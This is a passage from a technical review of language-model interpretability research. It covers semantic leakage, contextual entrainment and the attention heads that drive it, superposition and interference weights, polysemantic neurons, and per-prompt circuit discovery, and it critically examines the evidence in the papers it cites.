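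Part of the signal comes from the document alone. A classifier that used only the model's final-layer vector for the document, without comparing two runs, reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.83 and outperformed the full method on both Llama models. For the other seven models, comparing the runs raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.18.

The dates are also a problem, because older and newer articles may differ in ways unrelated to training. When Yu and colleagues matched the passages by topic, the AUC changed by less than 0.06 on the three models tested, but matching by topic doesn't remove the difference in dates. The method also worked on book excerpts, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97, but it did no better than chance on a third dataset, MIMIR. The researchers attribute this failure to MIMIR's training documents and new documents coming from different collections. That explanation is hard to accept, because such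 a difference should make the two groups easier for a classifier to tell apart.

Even a perfect detector of training documents wouldn't show whether a particular answer came from the context or from memory. A model may read a fact from the context even if it saw the same document in training, and it may recall a fact from memory even if the document is new, because other training documents contained it. Yu and colleagues say that their method doesn't certify which source an individual answer used, and they call for tests that force the model to use one source or the other, as AttriWiki tries to do.

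## When does irrelevant context really change the output?

OpenAI's GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". Liking yellow has no bearing on anyone's job, but the word "yellow" seems to have pushed the model towards a yellow vehicle. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues call this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024).

To measure it, they wrote 109 prompts that contain an irrelevant detail and paired each with a control that leaves the detail out. For example, the control for "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" is just "His favorite food is". They then checked which prompt's continuation was closer in meaning to "koalas". A pair scores 1 if the continuation of the prompt with the detail is closer, 0 if the control's is closer, and 0.5 for a tie. The leak rate is the average score, as a percentage. If the detail had no influence,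 the rate would be about 50%.

All 13 models they tested, from the GPT and Llama families, had rates well above that. With BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity, the rates ranged from 66.8% for Llama-2-7B to 78.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two other measures gave ranges of 61.2% to 71.7% and 72.8% to 85.5%. If half of the continuations leaked and the rest fell either way by chance, the rate would be 75%, so a rate of 75% doesn't mean that three quarters of them leaked.

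Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study also judged the pairs. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, they found a leak rate of 66.7%, below the automatic figures of 71.2% to 77.3%. In the Llama models, leakage was highest when the software always picked the most likely token, so random sampling isn't the cause. Llama models trained to follow instructions also leaked more than those without that training. Gonen and colleagues suggest that this training rewards specific, informative answers, and that using the irrelevant detail is an easy way to be specific.

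The paper defines leakage as an "undue" influence, stronger than one would expect in natural text. The experiment shows that the influence exists but not that it is undue, because it compares the output with what the model writes after a shorter prompt, not with what people write. A person who reads about a man who likes koalas may also expect the next sentence to relate to koalas. The influence of idioms is harder to justify. After a sentence in which a woman gives someone "the green light" for a project, GPT-3.5 made the envelope in the next sentence bright green.

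Image generators do something similar. In 2022, Royi Rassin and colleagues found that DALL-E 2, asked for "a zebra and a street", drew the zebra next to a zebra crossing.

### Words in the context become more likely

A simpler effect than semantic leakage doesn't depend on meaning. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that models give a token a higher logit if it has already appeared in the context, even if the token is random. They call this contextual entrainment.

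In one example, the model has to complete "Greece is located on the continent of". Putting "Japan is in Asia." before this prompt raises the logit of "Asia", and so does putting the single word "Asia" there. The experiments repeat this comparison for 15 kinds of fact, such as capitals, currencies and the colours of fruit, with three kinds of context. A related context states the same kind of fact about something else. An irrelevant context states a different kind of fact, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" before a question about mangoes. A random context is one arbitrary word, such as "Promotion".

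The table gives average changes for Llama-3.1-8B and the first column's range across all five models tested. The "distracting token" is the answer or word that appears in the context.

| Context | Logit of distracting token | Range over five models | Probability of distracting token | Logit of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | +4.08 | 3.23 to 4.10 | 0.5% → 3% | +0.75 |
| Irrelevant | +4.92 | 3.05 to 4.92 | 0.008% → 0.25% | −1.23 |
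| Random | +4.01 | 1.44 to 4.33 | 0.03% → 0.35% | −1.17 |

A gain of four logits is large, but these tokens start from such low probabilities that they usually remain unlikely, and the model's first choice often stays the same.

The related context also raised the logit of the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". After a sentence about Russians speaking Russian, they shifted to "Spanish" and similar tokens. That sentence shows that the continuation should name a language, though it doesn't contain the answer.

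False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the logit of "Asia", although Niu and colleagues give this comparison only as a chart. Entrainment therefore depends partly on what the context means, though it also occurs when the context is meaningless.

Researchers already knew that some attention heads, called induction heads, copy repeated sequences. If A is followed by B in a prompt and A appears again, these heads make B more likely to come next. This could partly explain why whole sentences have an effect. "White" follows "are" in "bananas are white", and "are" appears again in "They are", just before the answer. But induction heads can't easily explain the effect of a single random word at the start of the prompt, because no word comes before it.

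### When the answer itself changes

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measured how often six models' full written answers were correct. With no context, three base models, which had no instruction training, correctly answered an average of 67.9% of questions such as "Which country is Tokyo in?". Their average fell to 35.6% when a true but irrelevant statement, such as "Paris is part of France.", came before the question. The average for the instruction-tuned versions of the same models fell only from 80.3% to 76.2%.

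The base models varied widely around their average. Gemma-2-9B fell from 57.0% to 7.6%, while Mistral-7B fell from 67.4% to 54.4%. Liu and Chu marked answers by matching text, so some of the loss may come from correct answers in an unexpected form.

Instruction tuning reduced the harm here but increased semantic leakage. Both results can be right because the prompts about yellow and koalas have no correct answer. For such prompts, an irrelevant detail may be the only thing that makes one continuation more specific than another.

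Irrelevant context also affected the opinions models expressed. Liu and Chu took items from the World Values Survey, which covers social and political attitudes, and put a statement about one topic before a question about another. Among questions where the models' own answer had leaned towards the opposing side, the answer still leaned that way 63.6% of the time after an opposing statement and 54.9% of the time after a supporting one. Some of this change is instability rather than persuasion, since the figure was only 79.1% even when the context was the model's own earlier answer.

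### Finding the heads responsible

Niu and colleagues searched the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B for those that cause entrainment. Testing heads one at a time can miss those that have the same function, so they looked for a set of heads to switch off together.

The search gives every head $i$ an adjustable number $\alpha_i$ that controls how likely the software is to switch the head off, which means setting its output to zero. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, use a similar search and write its objective clearly. Let $M(x)$ be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the distracting token on prompt $x$, and $M_{\text{off}}(x)$ the same margin with the chosen heads off. The search minimises the average over prompts of

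$$-\big[M_{\text{off}}(x) - M(x)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{|H|}\sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where $|H|$ is the number of heads and $\sigma$ turns each $\alpha_i$ into a number between 0 and 1. The first part rewards sets of heads whose removal favours the right answer over the distracting one. The second part penalises switching off many heads. A switch that is only on or off has no useful gradient, so the software uses real on-off switches when it runs the model and a smooth approximation when it computes gradients.

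For questions about capitals, the search of Niu and colleagues found 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. For other kinds of fact it found between 30 and 110. Switching off the 36 heads nearly eliminated entrainment on new questions about capitals:

| | Logit of distracting token, no context | With context | Average rank, no context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 8.75 | 12.99 | 1,757 | 38 |
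| 36 heads off | 7.87 | 8.01 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

The gain from context fell from 4.24 logits to 0.14. The right answer kept the top rank in all four conditions.

One example suggests that entrainment is more than repetition. When the model was asked for the capital of Nigeria after the false statement "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", its second most likely token was "Berlin", which appears nowhere in the prompt, and "Moscow" was fourth. Switching off the heads moved "Berlin" down to 53rd and "Moscow" to 68th. At least some of these heads therefore seem to promote tokens associated with the prompt as well as tokens copied from it.

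Niu and colleagues report that switching off the heads had only a small effect on other abilities. Their results support this for arithmetic, spelling correction and translation, where accuracy fell by at most three percentage points. The evidence is weaker for recalling other kinds of fact. With the heads off, their figures for how often the right answer was among the top three tokens are identical to their top-ten figures for all 15 kinds of fact, which looks like a copying error. On the top-ten measure, most changes were small, but accuracy in naming a landmark's continent fell from 97% to 83%.

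### Does each kind of fact have its own heads?

Each search returned a different set of heads, so Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to a task or relation (a kind of fact, such as a country's capital). If so, reducing entrainment would require a separate search for every kind of question.

Their own controls make this conclusion doubtful. When they ran the search five more times on capitals alone, each run returned between 60 and 96 heads, and any two runs shared only 32% to 55% of the heads that either had found. This overlap is far above the 3% to 5% expected by chance, but runs on the same relation differ enough that different results for different relations are weak evidence that the relations use different heads. Several sets of heads may be able to do the same job, much as later layers made up for a missing one in the experiments of McGrath and colleagues.

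Switching off the heads found for capitals also helped on questions about the outside colour of fruit, raising the margin between the right and distracting answers from 2.14 to 7.45 logits. Switching off the heads found for fruit colours raised it to 13.82, but there were 80 of them.

In June 2026, Liu and Chu looked directly for shared heads. They trained a separate mask for each of 16 relations and kept the heads that at least half of the masks switched off. These made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads. They measured entrainment as the increase in a context sentence's average log-probability per token when the sentence is in the context. The averages over six models were:

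| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Change in accuracy, no context | Change in accuracy, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | | |
| Random heads | 2.01 | −4.1 points | −1.8 points |
| Heads for each relation | 0.05 | −6.8 points | +1.4 points |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | −2.3 points | +3.8 points |

The shared heads account for a little under half of the effect and do less damage. The rest of the effect could be relation-specific, or it could come from other general heads that narrowly missed the cutoff.

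Zheng and Shi made a closer comparison, because the sets in their main experiments all contained 80 heads. They used prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" for 19 relations in four families, including part–whole relations and categories. They kept only cases where the model gave the right answer the higher score without the distractor and where the distractor cut that margin by at least half a logit. About a quarter of the cases failed this filter, so a distractor doesn't always do measurable harm.

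Heads found on one relation improved the margin by 4.72 logits on that relation, 3.16 on others in the same family, and 2.80 on relations in different families. The heads therefore seem partly specific to their relation and partly general, since wholly specific heads should have produced a last figure near zero, and wholly general heads should have produced three roughly equal figures.

A search over all the relations at once did at least as well on average as searches on single relations, restoring 146% of the lost margin compared with 140%. Of the 80 heads it found, 75 also turned up in at least one of the 19 single-relation searches, but random sets of 80 would cover about 63 of them. The average overlap is better evidence, since a single-relation set shared about 33 heads with the general set and chance would give about 6. The same pattern appeared in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

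A recovery above 100% also shows that switching off these heads does more than cancel the distractor. Zheng and Shi ran a less disruptive test, activation patching, in which they replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with those from the prompt without the distractor. This restored 60% of the lost margin, which is probably a better estimate of how much of the distractor's effect passes through these heads at that position.

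Turning off the general set also did less harm to ordinary recall. With no distractor in the prompt, the right answer was among the top three tokens 82.9% of the time with all heads on, 84.1% with the general set off and 72.3% with the set for capitals off. A search on one relation may pick up heads that the model needs for recalling that relation. However, turning off the general set lowered top-ten accuracy from 66.9% to 61.0% on tasks that depend on using examples in the prompt.

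The evidence now favours a core set of heads shared across relations, with additional heads that matter more for some relations than others. Niu and colleagues' separate results fit this account, but their claim that the heads are specific to each relation is too strong.

### Do larger models have the same problem?

Whether larger models are more affected by distracting context depends on what the context contains. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured entrainment in two older families of models, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with up to 13 billion parameters. With related context, the distracting token's gain in Pythia fell from 4.78 logits at 410 million parameters to 3.69 at 12 billion. With irrelevant or random context, the gain grew with size in both families. Larger models seem better at discounting a wrong answer of the right type, but seem to respond more to words unrelated to the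 question.

Liu and Chu found that larger models had a weaker tendency to repeat whole sentences from the context. When the context was a survey opinion, entrainment in the Qwen3 models fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. But the context affected sentences it didn't contain more as the models grew. The gain for a supporting answer to the survey question rose from 0.06 to 0.27 over the same range. They suggest that larger models pick up more of a context's topic and style, which would make the influence look less like copying and more like semantic leakage.

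*Better and Worse with Scale* found that false statements had less effect on larger models, while Liu and Chu found that they had slightly more. The difference may come from the prompts. Liu and Chu used false statements about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France" before a question about Tokyo. Such statements bear on the question, so they aren't irrelevant context in the sense used here.

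### Does reading a word prepare the model to write it?

None of these studies explains why a random word should become more likely. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) proposes that reading a token activates the same pathways that would produce it as an answer. In the paper's example, "The answer is Paris. The capital of Italy is", reading "Paris" would activate parts of the model that promote "Paris", and may even suppress "Rome".

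To test a consequence of the idea, they ran two possible answers through the model separately, each with no other text, and took the difference between the resulting last-layer vectors. They then scored each component by how far its output moved along that direction when the prompt changed. The resulting circuits were nearly as good as those from gradient methods in four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. On name completion in GPT-2 small, for example, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's was 0.06, against 0.03 for edge attribution patching (0 is perfect). Pushing the model along these directions also changed its answers, reducing the probability of the right name to 0.014.

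This is indirect evidence for the hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that the vector for an input word overlaps with the direction that raises the word's logit. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output, so some overlap is likely even if different heads are involved in reading and writing. Saurez and colleagues also didn't measure entrainment. A direct test would check whether the heads that Niu and colleagues found are the ones that respond when the model reads a word by itself.

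### What a correct attribution would report

Suppose Llama-3.1-8B answers "Europe" to the question about Greece, and the effects of "Japan is in Asia" match the averages in the first table. The sentence raises the logit of "Europe" by 0.75, so it should get a small positive score for that answer. It also raises the logit of "Asia" by 4.08, so its score for why the model preferred "Europe" to "Asia" should be 0.75 − 4.08 = −3.33. Both scores are correct, although the sentence is irrelevant to where Greece is.

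By the same averages, the random word "Promotion" should get a score of −1.17 for the right answer, not zero. But the true effect might be close to zero on another prompt, so the averages can't confirm an individual score.

Some benchmarks for attribution methods add irrelevant sentences to a prompt and count any credit a method gives them as an error. Unless someone has checked that those sentences leave the output unchanged, these benchmarks may penalise the methods that describe the model most accurately.

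## How do shared components mix up the influence of different contexts?

Superposition may be one reason why text about one topic can disturb an answer about another. Because the feature directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. The studies of contextual entrainment didn't measure this overlap, so we can't say how much of their results it explains. A very small example can show how the interference arises.

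### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to store three features, which represent that a text is about museums, tax law or knitting. The largest overlap is smallest if the three directions are 120° apart:

$$w_M = (1, 0), \qquad w_T = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_K = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which is −0.5 for every pair. If $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, the layer holds the vector $h = \sum_j f_j w_j$. A later layer reads feature $i$ by projecting $h$ onto that feature's direction:

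$$w_i^\top h = f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i^\top w_j)\, f_j$$

The sum on the right is cross-talk from the other features. A ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, then removes some of it. The readings are in the order museums, tax law, knitting:

| Strengths of active features | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Museums 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Museums 1, tax law 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
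| Museums 1, tax law 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, all the cross-talk is negative, so the ReLU removes it. With two equally strong active features, each reads at half its true strength. If the tax law feature is weaker than the museums feature, its reading can drop to zero. A more elaborate decoder could still recover the right strengths here if at most two features are ever active. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that when all three are equally strong, they cancel out, and no decoder could distinguish that text from one with no active features.

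Storing features this way helps if they are rarely active together. The survey gives the example of two features that share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions. Suppose each feature is independently active, with a strength of 1, in a fraction $p$ of texts. The ReLU reading is wrong only when both are active, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing one feature perfectly and always reading the other as zero gives an error of $p$. If $p$ is 0.01, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

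Without a ReLU, a linear probe on the same dimension explains only half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. A mediocre probe result therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the information.

Small networks do learn such arrangements. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reproduce them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of this applies to real networks. A layer with thousands of dimensions can hold far more features with only slight overlaps,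 although many small disturbances can add up.

### Real disturbance and apparent connections

In the three-feature example, the overlap of −0.5 is also the virtual weight between any two features. Its consequences depend on whether the two features occur together.

A page about a museum's tax exemption activates the museum and tax-law features, and the museum content lowers the tax-law reading from 1 to 0.5. If a later layer uses that reading to answer a tax question, the museum content has weakened the signal that layer receives. This is irrelevant influence if the museum content has no bearing on the question.

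Now suppose that no text is ever about both knitting and tax law. The virtual weight between them is still −0.5. On a knitting text, it lowers the tax-law reading from 0 to −0.5, but the ReLU outputs zero in both cases. On a tax text, the knitting feature has a strength of zero, so it contributes nothing. The weight never changes the ReLU's output, but a global account of the model based on the weights would show knitting suppressing tax law as strongly as museums do, which is a spurious attribution.

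This distinction depends on the ReLU removing the cross-talk. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a positive overlap of about 0.31, so one active feature gives each of its two neighbours a false reading of 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading removes these errors but also lowers the active feature's reading to 0.69. Without such a correction, an active feature can disturb the reading of another feature even if the two never occur together. Features that never occurred together in the texts examined so far could also do so in new text. A prompt that mixes knitting instructions with tax rules would make the dormant weight matter.

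### A toy model of interference weights

In July 2025, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied such connections in a network that copies 100 features through 20 dimensions. Each feature is active 2% of the time. The network computes

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(Ux + b), \qquad U = W^\top W$$

where $W$ compresses the features and $U$ contains the virtual weights between them. Copying needs only the 100 weights that connect each feature to itself, but $U$ also has 9,900 weights between different features. They can't all be zero, since 100 directions of length one in 20 dimensions must include at least one pair with an overlap of 0.20 or more, positive or negative.

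Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference weights. One compares each observed weight with an ideal weight, the value it would have if the features didn't have to share dimensions:

$$U_{ij} = U_{ij}^{\text{ideal}} + U_{ij}^{\text{interference}}$$

The other asks what the weight does for the model's loss $L$, the measure of error that training reduces:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{without } U_{ij}) - L(\text{with } U_{ij})$$

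A weight is real if removing it noticeably increases the loss, and interference if removing it leaves the loss unchanged or reduces it. Both of our example weights are interference by this definition. The weight from knitting to tax law is interference because removing it changes nothing. On the page about the museum's tax exemption, both readings are 0.5 but should be 1, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The weight from museums to tax law is harmful because removing it corrects the tax-law reading and reduces the error to 0.25.

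The definitions don't always agree. If a feature's weight to itself is 0.7 but should be 1, the comparison with the ideal gives an interference of −0.3, while the loss definition counts the whole weight as real because the model would do worse without it. The loss definition also tests weights by removing one at a time, as leave-one-out does with sentences, so it can miss joint effects. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) raises this objection in its own version of the toy model.

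Olah and colleagues trained a second model with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the training examples. They compared each virtual weight in one model with its counterpart in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. This fits the idea that interference depends on how a particular run happened to arrange its features. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still didn't agree.

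The comparison helps only if the two runs arrange their features differently. Olah and colleagues found that in some versions of the toy model both runs reached the same arrangement, so the interference would also be the same. In a real model, researchers would also have to match the features of one run to those of the other.

Discarding all the small weights isn't a reliable way to remove interference, partly because useful connections may also be weak. Olah and colleagues built a harder task in which the network had to imitate randomly chosen connections between 128 features using 16 dimensions. The ideal strengths of these connections ranged from 0 to 1, and after training, many real weights were no larger than the interference weights. They had to search for settings that produced this overlap, so the toy model shows that it can happen but not how common it is. They had seen a similar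 overlap in a small language model, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* later found helpful and harmful weights at every size in another one-layer model.

Another reason is that interference weights can be especially large. Olah and colleagues trained a network on two sets of 100 features, with features from only one set active at a time. The weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because a strong negative overlap does no harm if the two features never occur together and the ReLU removes the interference. The most misleading connections may therefore be among the largest.

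Shared weights also make it harder to divide a network into parts with one job each. Suppose a model has to double the strengths of two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. It is correct to credit that weight with the doubling in both a museum text and a tax text, but the weight isn't specific to either topic.

Olah and colleagues describe all of this as preliminary and ask readers to take every claim with "low confidence". They suspect, but aren't fully convinced, that people who want to know the purpose of a model's computations can ignore interference weights. One hypothesis is that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. Someone studying such attacks would want to take interference weights into account.

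### Neurons that respond to several things

Many attribution methods score single neurons, and a neuron that responds to several concepts is easy to mislabel. Suppose researchers call a neuron "the tax-law neuron" because it responds strongly to tax documents. If it also responds to museums, a high score on a museum prompt may be correct, but describing that score as the influence of tax law would be wrong.

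In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) measured how often different classes in a dataset, such as positive and negative reviews, share important neurons. For each class, they ranked GPT-2's neurons by how strongly they activated and kept the top 30%. On IMDb film reviews, the sets for the two classes overlapped by more than 60%.

This is weaker evidence of mixed concepts than it seems. Two random sets of that size would share about 30% of their members. A neuron that is highly active on every input would also appear in both sets, even if it had nothing to do with whether a review was positive.

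The "neurons" in this study are also single numbers in the vectors that the model's layers produce. Elhage and colleagues argue that we have no reason to expect individual numbers in the residual stream to match features, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour the same. Two features could lie at right angles along $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. Each number would then change with both features, although the features don't overlap. Random starting weights can also lead one neuron to respond to several features even when the model has room to keep them apart, so such a neuron isn't proof of superposition.

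Haider and colleagues propose attributing a concept to a range of a neuron's activity instead of the whole neuron. If the neuron's activations on texts about a concept have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the range is

$$[\mu - \tau\sigma,\ \mu + \tau\sigma]$$

where $\tau$ sets the width. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on museum texts and 5 on tax texts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. With $\tau = 2$, the ranges are 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, so an activation of 2.2 would count as evidence of museums.

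One test of the ranges was to try to erase one concept from a model without damaging the others. Changing a neuron only when its activation was in the target concept's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than masking the whole neuron. For Llama-3.2-3B, the largest difference was 14 points. This is good evidence that a neuron's activation level carries information that a single label for the neuron leaves out.

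But the ranges don't separate every concept. In GPT-2's early layers they overlap heavily, and begin to separate only around the fifth or sixth layer. The ranges also overlap more in neurons that rank lower for a concept. In Llama, one neuron's typical technology texts were about computer chips, but the texts near the top of its technology range mixed in business topics such as subscription prices, and one near the bottom was about marathon runners.

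Haider and colleagues also found that the activations for each concept nearly always follow a bell curve, but two concepts can have perfect bell curves that overlap completely. Texts that combine concepts are another problem. If the neuron in our example adds its inputs, a page about a museum's tax exemption might give an activation of 2 + 5 = 7, which is in neither range.

### One word with two meanings

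Some neurons that appear to mix unrelated concepts may be responding to a single word. For example, a neuron that is active for both "bank" as a lender and "bank" as the side of a river may respond to the word "bank" before the model has distinguished the two meanings.

In April 2026, Ait Hou and Hwa tested this in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* with 407 words that have more than one meaning. They compared pairs of sentences whose target words were the same or different, with the same or different meanings, and measured how similar the MLP neurons' activity was at those words. In all nine models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings gave more similar activity than different words with the same meaning. For Llama-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

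They summarise the importance of word form as

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

where $M$ is the average similarity. A positive value means that a shared word matters more than a shared meaning. In GPT-2, $R$ falls from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers, as one would expect if the model gradually works out the meaning.

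Ait Hou and Hwa claim that the effect isn't simply inherited from the token embeddings, which represent a word identically whatever it means. Their own figures make this doubtful. They planned to treat a higher $R$ in the neurons than in the embeddings as evidence for the claim, but the embeddings had values of 0.71 to 0.88, higher than most of the values in GPT-2's layers. The main criticism holds whether or not the effect is inherited, since a neuron that responds to a repeated word isn't evidence that the model represents two unrelated concepts in the same neuron.

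It is harder to say how much apparent superposition this explains. For neurons that a standard score flagged as having several meanings, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word. But the researchers chose inputs containing words with several meanings, and they say the figure isn't a general rate. When they corrected the score for word form, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 changed category. They call this a conservative estimate because the correction covers only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word.

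Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate mixed features, had the same problem. Between 18% and 36% of the features active on these words barely distinguished the two meanings, and quadrupling the number of features in GPT-2's autoencoder made almost no difference. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example of such a feature responds about equally to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it represents word form, but a feature that responds to so many words probably isn't detecting any one of them, and may just be active on a lot of text.

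### Weighting overlap by use

The angle between two features doesn't show how often they interact. Museums, tax law and knitting all have the same overlap in our example, although some of these topics occur together and others don't. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, published a measure in September 2026 that includes this information. They call it effective interference:

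$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap between the directions of features $i$ and $j$, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. If museums and tax law occur together in 1% of texts, each with a strength of 1, their effective interference is −0.5 × 0.01 × 1 = −0.005. The effective interference between knitting and tax law is zero because they never occur together.

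The measure comes from the squared length of the stored vector. Two features at right angles, each with a strength of 1, give a squared length of 2. With an overlap of −0.5, the squared length is 1 + 1 + 2(−0.5) = 1, because the features partly cancel. Costa and Tolooshams call a negative interaction destructive and a positive one constructive, but the sign doesn't show whether the interaction improves or worsens the reconstruction or the model's answers.

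They applied the measure to sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features, about 40 of them active at a time, trained on a middle layer of the 160-million-parameter model Pythia-160M. During training, the total squared overlap between features rose, while squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Training seems to have separated the features that were often active together and let the others overlap. A researcher who looked only at overlap would have concluded that interference was increasing.

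In autoencoders that use separate directions for detecting a feature and for reconstructing it, the remaining constructive and destructive interactions together amounted to about 40% to 50% of the reconstruction's average squared length. After the destructive interactions cancelled some of the constructive ones, the net figure was about 15% to 25%.

These results describe the features that an autoencoder found, which may not be the ones the model uses. If the autoencoder splits one of the model's features into two, we learn little about the model from the interference between the halves. The measure also doesn't include the effect on later layers, so a large value doesn't show that the overlap changed an answer.

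Because effective interference is an average, it can also understate a rare combination. For explaining a single answer, the interaction on that input is more relevant. Costa and Tolooshams define it as $\rho_{ij} z_i z_j$, where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the two strengths on that input. The effective interference between museums and tax law is only −0.005, but on the page about the museum's tax exemption the interaction is −0.5, a hundred times larger.

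## Do different prompts use different circuits?

Most published circuits are averages over many prompts. A discovery method such as EAP-IG scores every connection between components on each prompt, averages the scores over a dataset, and keeps the connections with the highest averages. Suppose connection X adds 0.8 to the logit difference on half of the prompts and nothing on the rest, while connection Y adds 0.8 only on the other half. Both average 0.4, so the circuit contains both, even though only one of them contributes on any given prompt. Crediting the inactive connection for that prompt's output would be a spurious attribution. A connection that adds 0.8 on one prompt in twenty averages only 0.04 and may be left out of the circuit.

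Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created this problem on purpose. They mixed equal numbers of prompts from two tasks: addition, and entity binding, in which the model has to say which object is in a given box. They then built circuits from the top 5% of connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured their faithfulness, where 1 matches the full model:

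| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In the mixed circuit, 55% of the connections are in the entity-binding circuit but not in the addition circuit. Nothing in the mixed circuit's scores suggests that it combines two mechanisms. If we used it to explain "10 + 50 =", we would attribute the answer partly to those connections, even though many may have little effect on sums.

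### Tracing a single prompt

One remedy is to find a separate circuit for each prompt. *Query Circuits* (2025) aims to do this and reports that the usual discovery methods work poorly on a single prompt.

In February 2026, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced a method called ACC++ that needs only one forward pass. It explains why each attention head attends where it does. Let $x_d$ be the residual stream at the current token and $x_s$ the stream at the token the head attends to. Before softmax, the attention score is $x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s$, where $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key matrices. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions:

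$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s)$$

Each pair $(u_k, v_k)$ is a channel through which earlier components can influence the head. The residual stream is a sum of those components' outputs, so the score also splits into one part for each combination of component and channel. Franco and colleagues use the term "signal" for the part of a component's output that lies along one channel.

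ACC++ uses integrated gradients to rank signals by their effect on the attention weight after softmax. Measuring the effect after softmax matters because a signal that adds 2 to every token's score leaves the attention unchanged. ACC++ then removes signals, starting with the highest-ranked, until the weight falls below a threshold. Suppose a head gives "Alice" a weight of 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3. If removing the top signal lowers the weight to 0.5 and removing the next lowers it to 0.2, the trace includes those two signals. ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the right answer's logit and repeats this procedure backwards through the model.

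ACC++ uses only the model's own matrices, whereas the feature-pair method of Kamath and colleagues needs extra networks. However, ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, and it tests importance by checking whether a head still attends to the same token, not whether the model's answer changes. On name completion in GPT-2 small, its circuits averaged 154 connections, compared with 639 for the method it improves on.

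### Name order, wording and language

The right answer is the first name when the earlier prompt begins "Alice and Bob went to the store" and the second when it begins "Bob and Alice". Franco and colleagues traced prompts in both orders with 15 different wordings and grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, one for each order of the names in the prompt, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed a larger number of small groups that followed the prompt's wording.

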